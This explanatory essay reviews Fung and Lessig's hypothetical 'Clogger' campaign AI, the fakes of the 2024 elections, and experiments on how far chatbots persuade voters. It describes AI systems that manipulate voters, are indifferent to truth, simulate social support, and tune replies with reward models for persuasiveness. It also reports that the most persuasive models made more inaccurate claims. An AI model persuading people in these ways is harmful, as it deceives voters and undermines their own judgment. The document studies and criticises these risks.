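# Archon Fung and Lawrence Lessig's 2023 warning about AI and elections, and how it held up after 2024

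## What Fung and Lessig warned of in 2023

Clogger is an imaginary AI system that runs a political campaign by sending each voter personal messages and learning which ones change votes. Archon Fung, a political scientist, and Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar, invented it for a short essay in June 2023, seventeen months before the next US presidential election. In that essay, *Here's what it might look like if A.I. is deployed to sway elections*, Fung and Lessig (2023) argued that a contest between two such machines would no longer be democratic, even if officials counted every vote correctly.

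The essay was part of a wider worry about generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, sound or video on request. Much of that worry concerned fakes, especially deepfakes, which are AI-made sound, images or video that show a real person saying or doing something they did not. A deepfake serves as false evidence. One clip can reach millions of people, and a journalist who finds the original can expose it. Fung and Lessig warned instead about automated persuasion, in which a machine tries to persuade each voter separately and may never need to use false claims. People often conflate the two fears, though they require different evidence and remedies.

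### The question in the Senate

Fung and Lessig both teach at Harvard. Fung directs the university's Ash Center for Democratic Governance and Innovation and studies public participation, deliberation and transparency, according to the notes for the Ash Center's *Terms of Engagement*, a weekly show he co-hosts. Lessig is a professor at Harvard Law School and earlier founded Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's profile *Lawrence Lessig*.

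Their essay starts from an exchange at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on May 16, 2023, between Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Hawley had brought a research paper, *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion* (Chu, Andreas and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can then write messages and hold conversations, and adapted them to the online news, television or radio that a given group of people follows. The adapted models could predict how such groups answered national surveys on COVID-19 and consumer confidence, and did so best for people who follow the media closely.

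Hawley asked what would happen if companies, governments, campaigns or foreign actors took such predictions and used them to "fine-tune strategies to elicit certain responses" from voters. Chu and colleagues had only measured how well a model forecasts opinions that people already hold, not whether it can change them. Altman nevertheless called the subject "one of my areas of greatest concern" and widened it to the models' general ability to manipulate and persuade people one-on-one, according to the official transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*. He then turned to disclosure, regulation and public education, and did not explain how such manipulation might work. Fung and Lessig offered Clogger as the scenario Altman might have had in mind.

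Fear of fakes also came up at the hearing. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired it, opened with an imitation of his own voice. But Fung and Lessig picked up an exchange about persuasion. Later in the same round, Hawley came even closer to describing their machine when he imagined an AI system with personal data on everyone that would allow "individual targeting of a kind we have never even imagined before."

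### How Clogger would work

Campaigns had been microtargeting voters for two decades, choosing or writing political messages for small groups or individuals based on data about them. In practice they mostly targeted groups, using demographic models to reach small sets of like-minded people, according to Tech Policy Press's *What you need to know about generative AI's emerging role in political campaigns*. Somebody still had to write each version of a message, which kept the number of versions low.

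Clogger would use a language model to write texts, emails and social media posts, perhaps with images and video, individually for millions of people throughout the campaign. Advertisers, in comparison, place a relatively small number of ads and try to show each one to the right audience.

Fung and Lessig say Clogger would not only send many messages but also improve them through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a system repeats the actions that earn a reward. They point out that machines learned this way to beat every human at Go and chess. Clogger would be rewarded when a message changed someone's vote, so its messages should become more effective as the campaign went on.

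Clogger would get much less feedback than a game-playing program, a difficulty the essay does not address. A chess program can play millions of games and learn from the result of each. A presidential election happens once, at the end of the campaign, and the ballot is secret, so Clogger could not observe whether a message had won a vote. It would have to learn from substitutes such as clicks, replies, donations or survey answers, and a message that wins clicks may not win votes. Human campaigns rely on the same substitutes, so this does not make Clogger impossible, but it weakens the analogy with Go.

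The remaining ability is conversation. Clogger would adapt its messages to a voter's earlier replies and to what had worked on other people. A voter who complained about rent in March could get a message about rent in April, in wording that had persuaded similar voters in the meantime. Fung and Lessig compare this to ads that follow a person from one website to the next, but the comparison understates their idea because those ads cannot reply.

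### What follows from having a single goal

Clogger has one objective, to make its client win, and Fung and Lessig draw several consequences from it.

The machine's messages need not be about politics. If it predicts that a voter leans towards the opponent, it might send that person a stream of material about a favorite sport or show to bury the opponent's messages. It might time off-putting ads, such as the ads for incontinence products that Fung and Lessig suggest, to appear alongside the other side's appeals. Or it might manipulate a voter's social media groups so that family, neighbors and friends seem to support its candidate. Only this last tactic is plainly deceptive, and it misleads voters about the views of people they know, which doesn't require a forged recording of a politician.

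Truth is irrelevant to Clogger for the same reason. Language models sometimes produce false statements that sound right, which engineers call hallucinations. These are a defect in most uses but not in Clogger's, because accuracy was never its objective. Fung and Lessig go further and write that the machine "has no way of knowing what is true or false." They did not need so strong a claim, and it ties their argument to the weaknesses of 2023 models. A much better informed model with the same goal would still send whichever message was more likely to work, whether it was true or false.

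Finally, Clogger's strategy would be largely hidden. Clogger is a black box, a system whose inner workings people cannot interpret, so even the campaign that pays for it might not know why it does what it does. Reporters and opponents can watch a television ad and reply to it, but they would have a harder time with Clogger because each voter would see only their own messages. Researchers could still collect a sample of messages from volunteers and look for patterns.

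### Clogger against Dogger

Fung and Lessig imagine the Republican presidential campaign deploying Clogger in 2024. The Democrats would probably have to respond with their own machine, which Fung and Lessig call Dogger. If both machines worked, the election might come down to which worked better.

Fung and Lessig see little hope that campaigns would agree to hold back. In the revised text, Scientific American's *How AI Could Take Over Elections*, they write of these machines that "competitive pressures would make their use almost irresistible." Consultants might regard using such a tool as a professional duty, since clients hire them to win. Once one side has the machine, the other can hardly do without it. As in an arms race, each campaign might prefer a world without the machines and still buy one. This depends on campaign managers believing that the machines work, a condition that Fung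 and Lessig state themselves.

Fung and Lessig argue that such an election would not be democratic, even with speeches, ads, voting and an honest count, because an election is supposed to convey voters' judgment about candidates and policies to government. In the contest they describe, a system with no political ideas produces the winning content, and people vote for reasons that may have nothing to do with what the winner proposed. A candidate would win on paper, but in their view "a machine would have won the election rather than a person." Pundits would explain the result afterwards, but Fung and Lessig think probably nobody would really know the reason for it.

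The damage would continue after the inauguration. A president who won this way might carry out the party's program, but could not claim that voters had asked for it. Or the president might pursue only reelection, adopting whatever words and policies the machine predicts will secure a second term. Fung and Lessig call this clogocracy, a system in which the better machine, rather than the voters' judgment, determines who governs.

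A skeptic will say that this describes politics as it already was. Campaigns have long tested slogans on focus groups and sold candidates on charm, and many people have voted for reasons that have little to do with policy. Fung and Lessig partly concede the point, since they present Clogger as increasing the scale, and "potentially the effectiveness", of techniques that campaigns have used since the early 2000s. They add that a human campaign, however cynical, has people in it who hold political views and know roughly what they are doing. It is debatable whether that is a difference in kind. The charge also depends on how Clogger persuades people. If it won votes mainly by giving them relevant and accurate reasons to prefer its candidate, it would be odd to say that they had been cheated of their judgment.

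### The remedies they proposed

Fung and Lessig discuss privacy protection first. Clogger needs personal data to pick its targets, tailor messages to them, and track them through the campaign, so any data that companies or lawmakers withhold should weaken it. This argument depends on messages being more persuasive when the sender knows more about the recipient, which researchers can test.

Fung and Lessig also suggest that election commissions could ban such machines or regulate them severely. The First Amendment is an obstacle to this in the United States, because it protects political speech more strongly than almost any other kind, and they admit that many leading academics think it rules out such regulation. Lessig had argued against that view before ChatGPT existed. In *The First Amendment Does Not Protect Replicants*, Lessig (2021) wrote that courts should not extend the amendment to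 "replicant" speech, his term for the output of sufficiently sophisticated machines. Fung and Lessig repeat the argument in their 2023 essay, saying that a nation may decide to give machines rights but should do so deliberately, not by assuming that the framers of 1789 had AI in mind. A campaign using Clogger could object that the machine's messages are the campaign's own speech. Fung and Lessig do not spell out a reply, but their description of Clogger gives them one, since the machine devises content that no candidate or party thought of.

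Fung and Lessig look to Europe for a working model. In May 2023 two committees of the European Parliament adopted, by 84 votes to 7 with 12 abstentions, a draft position on the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The amendments added AI systems "to influence voters in political campaigns" to the "high-risk" category, according to the Parliament's press release *AI Act*. The law subjects high-risk systems to extra obligations and scrutiny but does not ban them. According to *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* in eucrim, a European law journal, the new entry excluded systems whose output voters never encounter directly, such as tools that organize a campaign's logistics. The category would therefore cover Clogger, which writes to voters itself, but might not cover software that only told human staff whom to call.

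The mildest remedy is disclosure. The law could forbid bots to pose as people, as California and European regulators had already done in part. It could also require campaigns to label machine-written messages. Altman had asked for much the same at the hearing, saying that people need to know if they are talking to an AI. Fung and Lessig would also have the label explain why the recipient is getting the message. Their sample label says that a fictional candidate's committee is sending the message because Clogger predicts it will "increase your chances of voting for Sam Jones by 0.0002%."

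### What 0.0002% would amount to

The authors do nothing more with that number, but it repays a little arithmetic, which is not theirs. Read as percentage points, 0.0002% is two chances in a million. To the person who gets the message it is nothing. If the campaign sends the message to 100 million people, however, the expected gain is

100,000,000 × 0.000002 = 200 votes.

Two hundred votes would rarely decide a national election either, but Clogger can write any number of messages. If it sent each of the same 100 million people a thousand messages, all as effective as the first, it would gain 200,000 votes, or 0.2 percent of the total. At that rate, it would gain 10,000 votes in a state where five million people vote. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by fewer than 12,000 votes.

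This holds only if the effects of the messages add up, and there are good reasons to doubt that they would. The voters who are easiest to sway will be swayed early, so later messages will have only harder cases left. People also tire of a sender who writes a thousand times. And Dogger would be sending the same voters messages for the other side.

An effect of two in a million would also be hard to measure. To detect it with an ordinary randomized trial in an evenly divided electorate, a campaign would need about a trillion people in each group. A machine could only estimate such a small effect for a particular message by pooling results from many similar messages and relying on a model of how voters behave. The two-in-a-million figure is best taken as an illustration of how a campaign might gain from influence too slight for any single voter to notice.

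### The claims to test

Fung and Lessig did not predict that Clogger would decide the 2024 election. Their sentences about that year begin with "if", and the Ash Center's *Democracy and AI* page, which lists the essay, calls the machine "hypothetical." An election without Clogger, or with few convincing fakes, therefore does not refute them. They never use the word "deepfake", and they mention images and video only briefly, as possible parts of a personal message. The fakes that drew most of the attention in 2024 are a separate concern from the one they raised.

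Fung and Lessig made separate claims, each of which could be true or false regardless of the others. Their claim about capability is that a machine that writes personal messages, learns from the responses and keeps up a conversation can change how people vote by enough to matter. Experiments can test this and show whether the gain in persuasion comes from personal data, training or the conversation itself.

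Fung and Lessig also argue that if such a machine works, competition will drive campaigns to use it, whatever the people running them would prefer. The relevant evidence is what campaigns buy and build. Slow adoption would count against the claim only if campaigns had good reason to think the tools worked and still didn't use them.

The last claim, about democracy, is that an election decided by such machines would lose its meaning even if the votes were counted honestly. No experiment can settle that, because it depends on what elections are for. Evidence is still relevant, because it matters a great deal whether the machines persuade people with reasons they could defend or, in the essay's closing phrase, by pushing their "many buttons."

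## Fake media and robocalls in the 2024 elections

The best-known fake of the 2024 US presidential campaign was a robocall, an automated phone call that plays a recorded or synthetic voice to many people. Thousands of voters received it on the evening of Sunday, January 21, two days before New Hampshire's primary. A voice like President Joe Biden's dismissed Republican tactics as "a bunch of malarkey", a favorite Biden word, then urged people to "save your vote for the November election", falsely implying that voting in the primary would prevent them from voting in November.

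### The New Hampshire case

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script and ordered the calls. He had worked for Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the Democratic nomination, but Phillips's campaign denied any part in the scheme, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Kramer hired Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, to imitate the president with voice-cloning software. Carpenter told NBC News that he made the recording in less than 20 minutes, that it cost $1, and that he was paid $150, according to the copy of the interview in the AI Incident Database.

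The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, found in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) that Kramer then gave a calling firm a list of likely Democratic voters, and that the firm had placed 9,581 calls by 7:12 that evening. New Hampshire was holding its primary in defiance of the national party and Biden had not put his name on the ballot, so some of his supporters were running a campaign to write it in. Kramer made the calls appear to come from a leader of that campaign. He told investigators that he chose the number deliberately and wanted a local one because people are more likely to answer it.

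Kramer says he meant to warn the public about AI. The timing "gave me a way to wake up the whole country", he told the Associated Press in an interview that Fortune (2024) carried. The FCC concluded that he had intended to defraud voters and cause harm, and fined him $6 million in September 2024. The fine was for falsifying the caller ID, so a human impersonator who did the same would have broken the same law.

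In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. He had argued that the suppression law did not apply because the unsanctioned primary was only a straw poll. The League of Women Voters and three voters sued him separately under federal and state law, in a civil case with a lower burden of proof. Kramer never appeared, so the court took their factual allegations as true. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), a magistrate judge recommended awarding each voter $7,500. In November 2025 the court ordered Kramer to pay the full $22,500 and banned him from similar conduct nationwide. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Kramer said he would pay neither the voters nor the FCC. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, had agreed to pay the FCC $1 million. The penalties may do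 more to make phone companies careful than to deter people like Kramer.

No one knows how many voters stayed home because of the call. The three plaintiffs all realized that Biden had not called them, and all three voted, but people who sue over a robocall are not typical of the people who received it. Biden won the primary as a write-in candidate. Even if one call in a hundred had kept someone from voting, fewer than 100 votes would have been lost.

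The robocall was technically much simpler than Clogger. Everyone on Kramer's list heard the same recording, which could not answer questions or improve from call to call.

### Fakes in other countries

An example of what people feared came days before Slovakia's 2023 election, when a fake recording in which a liberal party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote spread widely online. In *The apocalypse that wasn't* (2024), a retrospective on the following year, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders say that similar incidents happened many times in 2024, but that it is unclear whether any had a real effect.

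In Moldova, one fake video showed the pro-Western president endorsing a party friendly to Russia, and another showed her banning a popular tea. Frazier (2025) points out in *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections* that she won reelection. The videos may still have lost her some votes, but not enough to defeat her. In Bangladesh, a conservative Muslim-majority country, a fake video showed an opposition lawmaker in a bikini. Such a video can humiliate its target even if many viewers doubt it.

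Elsewhere, the most visible uses of AI fooled hardly anyone. Indonesia's Prabowo Subianto, a former general whom critics accuse of human rights abuses, won the presidency after a campaign that used AI-made cartoons to present him as lovable. In India, people used deepfakes more for trolling than for spreading false information. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe both cases in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, along with a deceptive Indian video made without AI. An editor cut the word "not" from the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi's statement that Narendra Modi would not win.

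### Counting the fakes

The magazine WIRED compiled a database of 78 cases of AI use in elections around the world in 2024, which Kapoor and Narayanan sorted by apparent intent. In 39 cases, somebody had tried to deceive people. The other 39 included parodies, openly translated speeches and chatbots that gave voters wrong answers by mistake. Four of the deceptive cases were financial scams using politicians' faces. Counting only political communication leaves 35 deceptive cases out of 74.

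For each deceptive case, they then estimated the cost of making a similar fake without AI by hiring a photo editor, video editor or voice actor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. One video in the database turned out to feature a hired actor and no AI.

The estimate is convincing for single items. Kramer could have hired a Biden impersonator for a modest fee, and the recording would have worked about as well. But a few hundred dollars per item adds up for anyone who wants thousands of different posts in several languages, and the study contains little about that kind of use. The database also includes only what journalists noticed. A similar list from the German Marshall Fund, which began collecting in September 2023, has 133 entries.

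Other counts suggest older methods were far more common. The News Literacy Project, which documented misinformation about the US election, found "cheap fakes" seven times as often as AI-made content. Cheap fakes are deceptive images or recordings made without AI, for instance by slowing down a video or giving an old photo a false caption. In Bangladesh they were more than 20 times as common as deepfakes, according to Kapoor and Narayanan.

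Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated in the 2024 elections, a figure repeated in *'Not the AI election'*, a retrospective for the fact-checking site PolitiFact (Tuquero, 2024). The figure is a share of what fact-checkers chose to examine, so it does not measure how many people saw the fakes, and Meta has an interest in reporting a low number. According to Tech Brew (2024), OpenAI said it had shut down more than 20 election influence operations that used its tools, and that they had not gained much traction.

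The Abundance Institute, a technology policy organization, collected data for about 42 weeks and reported in *Part V* that it had found no evidence that generative AI had harmed the process or the outcome of the US election. Tim Harper, who co-wrote a report on the subject for the Center for Democracy and Technology, said in Marketplace's *How U.S. political campaigns have used generative AI* (2026) that deceptive use had been limited and that campaigns had used AI to work faster rather than to persuade voters.

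### Why many researchers call the fears overblown

Two communication researchers, Simon and Altay (2025), make the fullest argument in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. A fake can affect an election only if somebody makes it, voters see it, and it changes what they think or do. AI makes fakes cheaper to produce, but Simon and Altay argue that it helps much less with reaching voters and influencing them, which were always the difficult steps.

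During an election, people already get more messages than they can take in. Most rely on a few news sources they trust. False content mainly reaches a small group of people who look for it and already have plenty. Simon and Altay reason that making more of it will not increase demand.

They also expect more realistic fakes to make little difference. A crude fake is enough to convince someone who wants to believe it, and for everyone else the source matters more than how real it looks. A poor phone video that the BBC shares will have far more impact than a polished one from an unknown account.

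This reasoning is weaker when a trusted source spreads the fake. Donald Trump already had his followers' trust when he posted images, some of them AI-made, that implied Taylor Swift and her fans supported him. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that his supporters could have made similar pictures with Photoshop or handed out T-shirts at a rally. That is true, but it only addresses how much AI contributed and leaves open whether such posts do harm.

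Simon and Altay's best evidence comes from large field experiments on persuasion. In one, Aggarwal and colleagues showed about 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months. The ads had small but statistically significant effects on turnout. In another, researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout or on how people felt about the candidates. If hundreds of professionally made ads do so little, it is hard to see why a handful of fakes would do much more. A deepfake might contain a shocking revelation, which an ordinary ad seldom does, but reporters would also try to check it.

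Schneier and Sanders agree that AI did not cause the "death of truth." They give more weight than Simon and Altay to campaigns' less visible uses of AI, such as translating speeches, drafting fundraising emails and analyzing opinion. A Harvard review panel, described in the Ash Center's *The Role of AI in the 2024 Elections* (2024), agreed that most of the fears had not come true. Schneier was one of its three members, so the two verdicts are not independent. Another member, Danielle Allen, warned that AI's combined effects might still change politics in ways nobody can yet predict.

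Some of the reasons people gave for the quiet year are temporary. Who Targets Me, a group that tracks online political advertising, lists one in *Why didn’t AI 'happen’ in 2024’s elections?*, which says that AI tools "aren't very good yet." Simon and Altay's argument does not depend on the tools being poor, because scarce attention and stubborn voters would remain obstacles however good the fakes became.

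### Objections

The counts measure how many fakes people found, not whether the fakes changed votes. To learn that, researchers would need to compare people who saw a deepfake with similar people who did not, which is hard to arrange for a clip that spreads without warning in the last week of a campaign. A lack of evidence is therefore a weaker reason to rule out an effect here than in the ad experiments, which had comparison groups. It is still reasonable to doubt that fakes swung the US presidential election, but there is less reason to doubt that one could swing a local race with a few thousand voters and no newspaper.

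Fakes can also do harm without changing votes. Daniel Schiff, a technology policy researcher at Purdue University who helps run a database of political deepfakes, told Tuquero that the deepfakes had seemed to stir up "partisan animus" quite effectively. Most of the fakes in the database were satire, and the next largest group was meant to damage someone's reputation. After Trump and JD Vance falsely claimed that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets, AI-made pictures on the theme flooded social media. They gave people who liked the story a new way to enjoy it and pass it on, though they did not start the rumor and probably few people mistook them for real photographs.

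This fits Simon and Altay's view that people seek out what they already agree with, but content that reaches only committed partisans may still make them angrier. Schiff's remark is an expert's impression, however, and does not separate the effect of the pictures from that of the speeches they illustrated.

Politicians also dismissed real evidence as AI-generated. Trump said that a genuine photo of a crowd of Kamala Harris supporters was made with AI. Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI when CNN reported on offensive comments he had made on a pornography forum. Researchers call this the liar's dividend. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can claim that real evidence is fake. The Ash Center panel noted the same behavior, and Kapoor and Narayanan list it among the real dangers of AI, though they leave it out of their analysis.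 A count of fakes would miss these denials because the liar doesn't have to make a fake. It is unclear how many voters believed them. Reporters could refute Trump's claim because many people had photographed the crowd, but a politician caught on a single recording would be harder to contradict.

The last objection is that the precautions worked. In February 2024, less than three weeks after Kramer's calls, the FCC confirmed that existing limits on artificial voices in phone calls cover AI voices. Sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections. Meta required political advertisers to disclose their use of AI, and OpenAI's image generator refused about 250,000 requests for pictures of candidates. Schiff and Frazier both think such measures mattered. Frazier also wants to make some of the companies' voluntary measures compulsory, because a later chief executive could drop them.

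Other evidence suggests that AI companies' restrictions had little effect. Schneier and Sanders call OpenAI's enforcement of its ban on political uses ineffective, and PolitiFact easily got Meta's tool to produce pictures that could support the pet rumor. If fakes are as easy to make without AI as Kapoor and Narayanan believe, the companies' refusals to make them probably did not prevent much deception. The dispute still matters for later elections. Attention will remain scarce, but companies can quickly abandon their policies, and Kramer's unpaid fine does little to deter other consultants.

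### Why creators often show that they used AI

Many people who made political content with AI did not want to hide it. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around those countries' 2024 elections. They spoke to fact-checkers, journalists and others who try to counter manipulation in both places, and in India they also spoke to people who make the content, such as influencers and political consultants.

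They sort AI portrayals of candidates by whether the use of AI is obvious and whether the portrayal is flattering. Only one of the four combinations is the kind of deepfake most people fear.

| | AI use is obvious | AI use is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | A cloned voice of the candidate singing | A speech dubbed into other languages with the candidate's approval |
| Hostile | A video filter that turns the user into an angry, scolding candidate | A speech altered to include controversial statements |

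The Indian creators had practical reasons to avoid deceptive fakes. A fake could bring a defamation case or ruin an influencer's business, which depends on an audience that takes years to build and that advertisers will pay for. One technologist who made AI content for politicians began adding a visible watermark after a scandal over a deepfake of an actress.

They also lost little by being open. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, said his team had made an image of a candidate deliberately cartoonish so people would see it was not real. He said viewers who understood the message "do not care whether the image is real." This is a creator's opinion of his own work, and nobody tested it on voters. But it suggests why detecting deepfakes, which took up much of governments' and fact-checkers' effort, addresses only part of the problem. A "made with AI" label would not have weakened Shrivastav's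 image, because anyone could already see that it was.

Fear of lawsuits and lost reputation restrains people who work under their own names but does little to restrain anonymous accounts or foreign governments. Daepp and colleagues found that AI helped these actors write the same message in many wordings, so that a coordinated campaign looked like a crowd of individuals. It also helped them turn text into video and work in languages they did not speak well. Daepp and colleagues consider these gains in efficiency a greater risk than realistic fakes. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated costs one fake at a time, so their estimates are least useful for assessing this kind of use.

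### What 2024 showed about Clogger

Almost all of this evidence concerns fakes, not automated persuasion. No campaign appears to have tried a system like Clogger in 2024, though a few used parts of one. Takahiro Anno, an obscure candidate for governor of Tokyo, had an AI avatar that answered 8,600 questions from voters, and he finished fifth out of 56. In India, Daepp and colleagues heard of people tailoring videos to viewers' caste and occupation. Neither example shows a system that tracked individual voters and learned which messages persuaded them, so the 2024 elections did not test the essay's claim about what such a system could do.

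The 2024 elections provide only a little evidence about the claim that competition would force campaigns to adopt such machines. Harper observed that campaigns used AI for speed, which shows that they had not yet adopted the machines. They may have doubted that AI could persuade anyone, or they may not have had time to build the tools.

Only some of the arguments against the fear of fakes apply to Clogger. Clogger does not depend on people's appetite for false stories, and exposing a fake would not stop it. But it would face the same shortage of attention, and the finding that voters are hard to sway directly challenges it. The experiment with 754 ads per person comes close to the thousand messages per voter in the arithmetic on Fung and Lessig's sample label. But those were ordinary ads that could not respond to viewers, so the experiment does not show whether a machine that adapts to each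 voter and answers back would do better.

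## Whether AI messages and conversations change votes

Clogger would write to each voter individually, learn from the responses which messages work, and keep up a conversation. Researchers have since tested versions of all three abilities, mostly in online surveys rather than in campaigns. They usually report a persuasion effect, the average difference in attitude or vote intention between people who got a message and those in a comparison group.

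### What campaign contact usually achieves

AI would not need to change many votes to outperform human campaigns. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017), the political scientists Kalla and Broockman combined 40 field experiments, which test messages on real voters during real campaigns. On average, contact and advertising had no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Nine more experiments that they ran themselves also showed an average effect of zero.

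Persuasion can work in some cases even when its average effect is zero. Working America, a labor-affiliated group that sends canvassers to voters' homes, ran experiments early in a campaign to learn which voters it could persuade, then concentrated on them. Kalla and Broockman (2017) report in *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* that in one state this brought in 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls, experience and intuition. This was a limited, manual version of what Fung and Lessig expected Clogger to do automatically.

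Survey experiments produce much larger effects than field experiments, even when the persuader is human. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) showed Americans a three-minute video in which a teacher argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. Support rose by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later. The researchers had told people to watch carefully, which no campaign can do. Comparing an AI's ten-point effect in a survey with the zero effect in field experiments would therefore be misleading. A fairer test compares AI with human-made messages in the same kind of survey.

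### Messages written for one voter

Fung and Lessig's case for privacy protection assumes that a message is more persuasive when the sender knows more about the recipient. Early evidence was mixed. In 2024, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found no clear advantage for political messages that GPT-4 had tailored to individual readers over untailored ones. But other researchers reported that tailoring worked well.

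Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published a much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, in Science in December 2025. They ran three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models, and then rated their agreement again. The statements covered 707 issues.

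The researchers tried three ways of personalizing the model's replies. They put a participant's initial opinion and reasons into the model's instructions, trained the model on conversations labeled with personal details such as age and party, or used those details to select its replies. Personalization added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point.

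That gain is real but only about a twentieth of the total. If the same holds in campaigns, a law that kept personal data from Clogger would barely weaken its messages. The law might do more to hinder the selection of voters to contact, since Working America's gain came from finding the right voters.

### Learning which messages work

Larger models were more persuasive, and each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. But two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were the same size and differed only in post-training, the further training that shapes a finished model for a purpose, were 3.5 points apart.

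Hackenburg and colleagues also built a system similar to Clogger's learning mechanism. They trained a second AI system, called a reward model, on 56,283 conversations whose effects they had measured, so that it could predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one it rated most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that two open models achieved without it. It also made a model small enough to run on a laptop at least as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too alike for the choice to matter much. Unlike Clogger, the system did not keep learning from the people it talked to.

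Telling a model to supply facts and evidence also made it 27 percent more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive, and worked better than telling it to use stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. But in Chen, Kalla and Le's *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the same kind of instruction cut GPT-4.1's effect from about 17 points to 13.

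In the Science study, greater persuasion came with less accuracy. Fact-checking rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would raise the effect to 15.9 points, with 30 percent of its claims inaccurate, compared with 16 percent in the average condition. But telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News for *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Perhaps a model that has to produce many claims runs out of accurate ones. Fung and Lessig expected Clogger to be indifferent to truth, and these results suggest how a model could end up that way without being told to lie.

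A real Clogger would lack the measurements that made this training possible. The researchers knew each person's opinion before and after the conversation. A campaign cannot see how each person voted, and each answer to a voter survey provides little information. If one message won two percentage points more votes than another, a campaign would need roughly 10,000 survey answers per message to establish the difference by the usual statistical standards. Asking people beforehand how they plan to vote would reduce that number considerably, but a machine comparing thousands of messages would still need many answers.

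A campaign could get around part of this by training its AI on conversations with paid participants before the race. Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated that a conversation with an American on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, costs about $2.39. At that price, 56,283 conversations would cost about $135,000, which a serious statewide campaign could easily afford. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) could not share most of their transcripts from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* because of a policy of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that took part in this research. The policy exists partly because conversations labeled with their effects could be used to train persuasion models.

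The harder problem is that a machine trained on a substitute for votes learns to produce whatever the substitute measures. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots try to get British adults to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. Of eight strategies, supplying information about the issue changed opinions the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points.

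So a Clogger that learned from opinion surveys would have chosen the least effective strategy for getting people to act, although even that strategy worked. The lack of a correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the strategies won such similar numbers of signatures that a link would have been hard to detect. Choosing a candidate resembles holding an opinion, while turning out to vote resembles signing a petition, so a machine trained on surveys might be better at changing minds than at getting supporters to the polls.

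Replies are an even worse guide to whether messages change votes. NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* reports that campaign bots already collect voters' replies and use them to shape later messages. One vendor told NPR that some people talk to its bot for hours. A bot rewarded for long conversations could learn to please people who enjoy arguing with it, whether or not they might change their votes.

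### What conversation adds

In the Science study, people who read a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved 6.9 points, and people who talked with it moved 10.5. But *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in which neither conversations nor customized messages were more persuasive than a single basic argument. The Science study was much larger, so it was better able to detect a difference of three or four points.

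The closest test of Clogger's actual goal was a companion study in Nature, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025). About two months before the 2024 election, the researchers asked 2,306 Americans how they felt about Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. Each person then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of the two. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to be respectful, rely on facts, and adapt to the person's stated preferences.

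The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale when it discussed policy, roughly four times the effect of political ads, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). The ratio is approximate because the figure for ads came from earlier experiments with different participants. About a third of the chatbots' effect remained a month later, as Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both studies. The effects reached double digits in Massachusetts, where the conversations were about a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Most people had presumably thought far less about that measure than about Trump.

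A shift on a 100-point scale doesn't always change a vote, since someone whose support for Trump falls from 90 to 86 will still vote for him. Lin and colleagues therefore also asked people whom they would vote for if the election were held that day. Americans who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose Harris, and 2.2 points less likely to choose Trump, than those who had talked to the pro-Trump chatbot.

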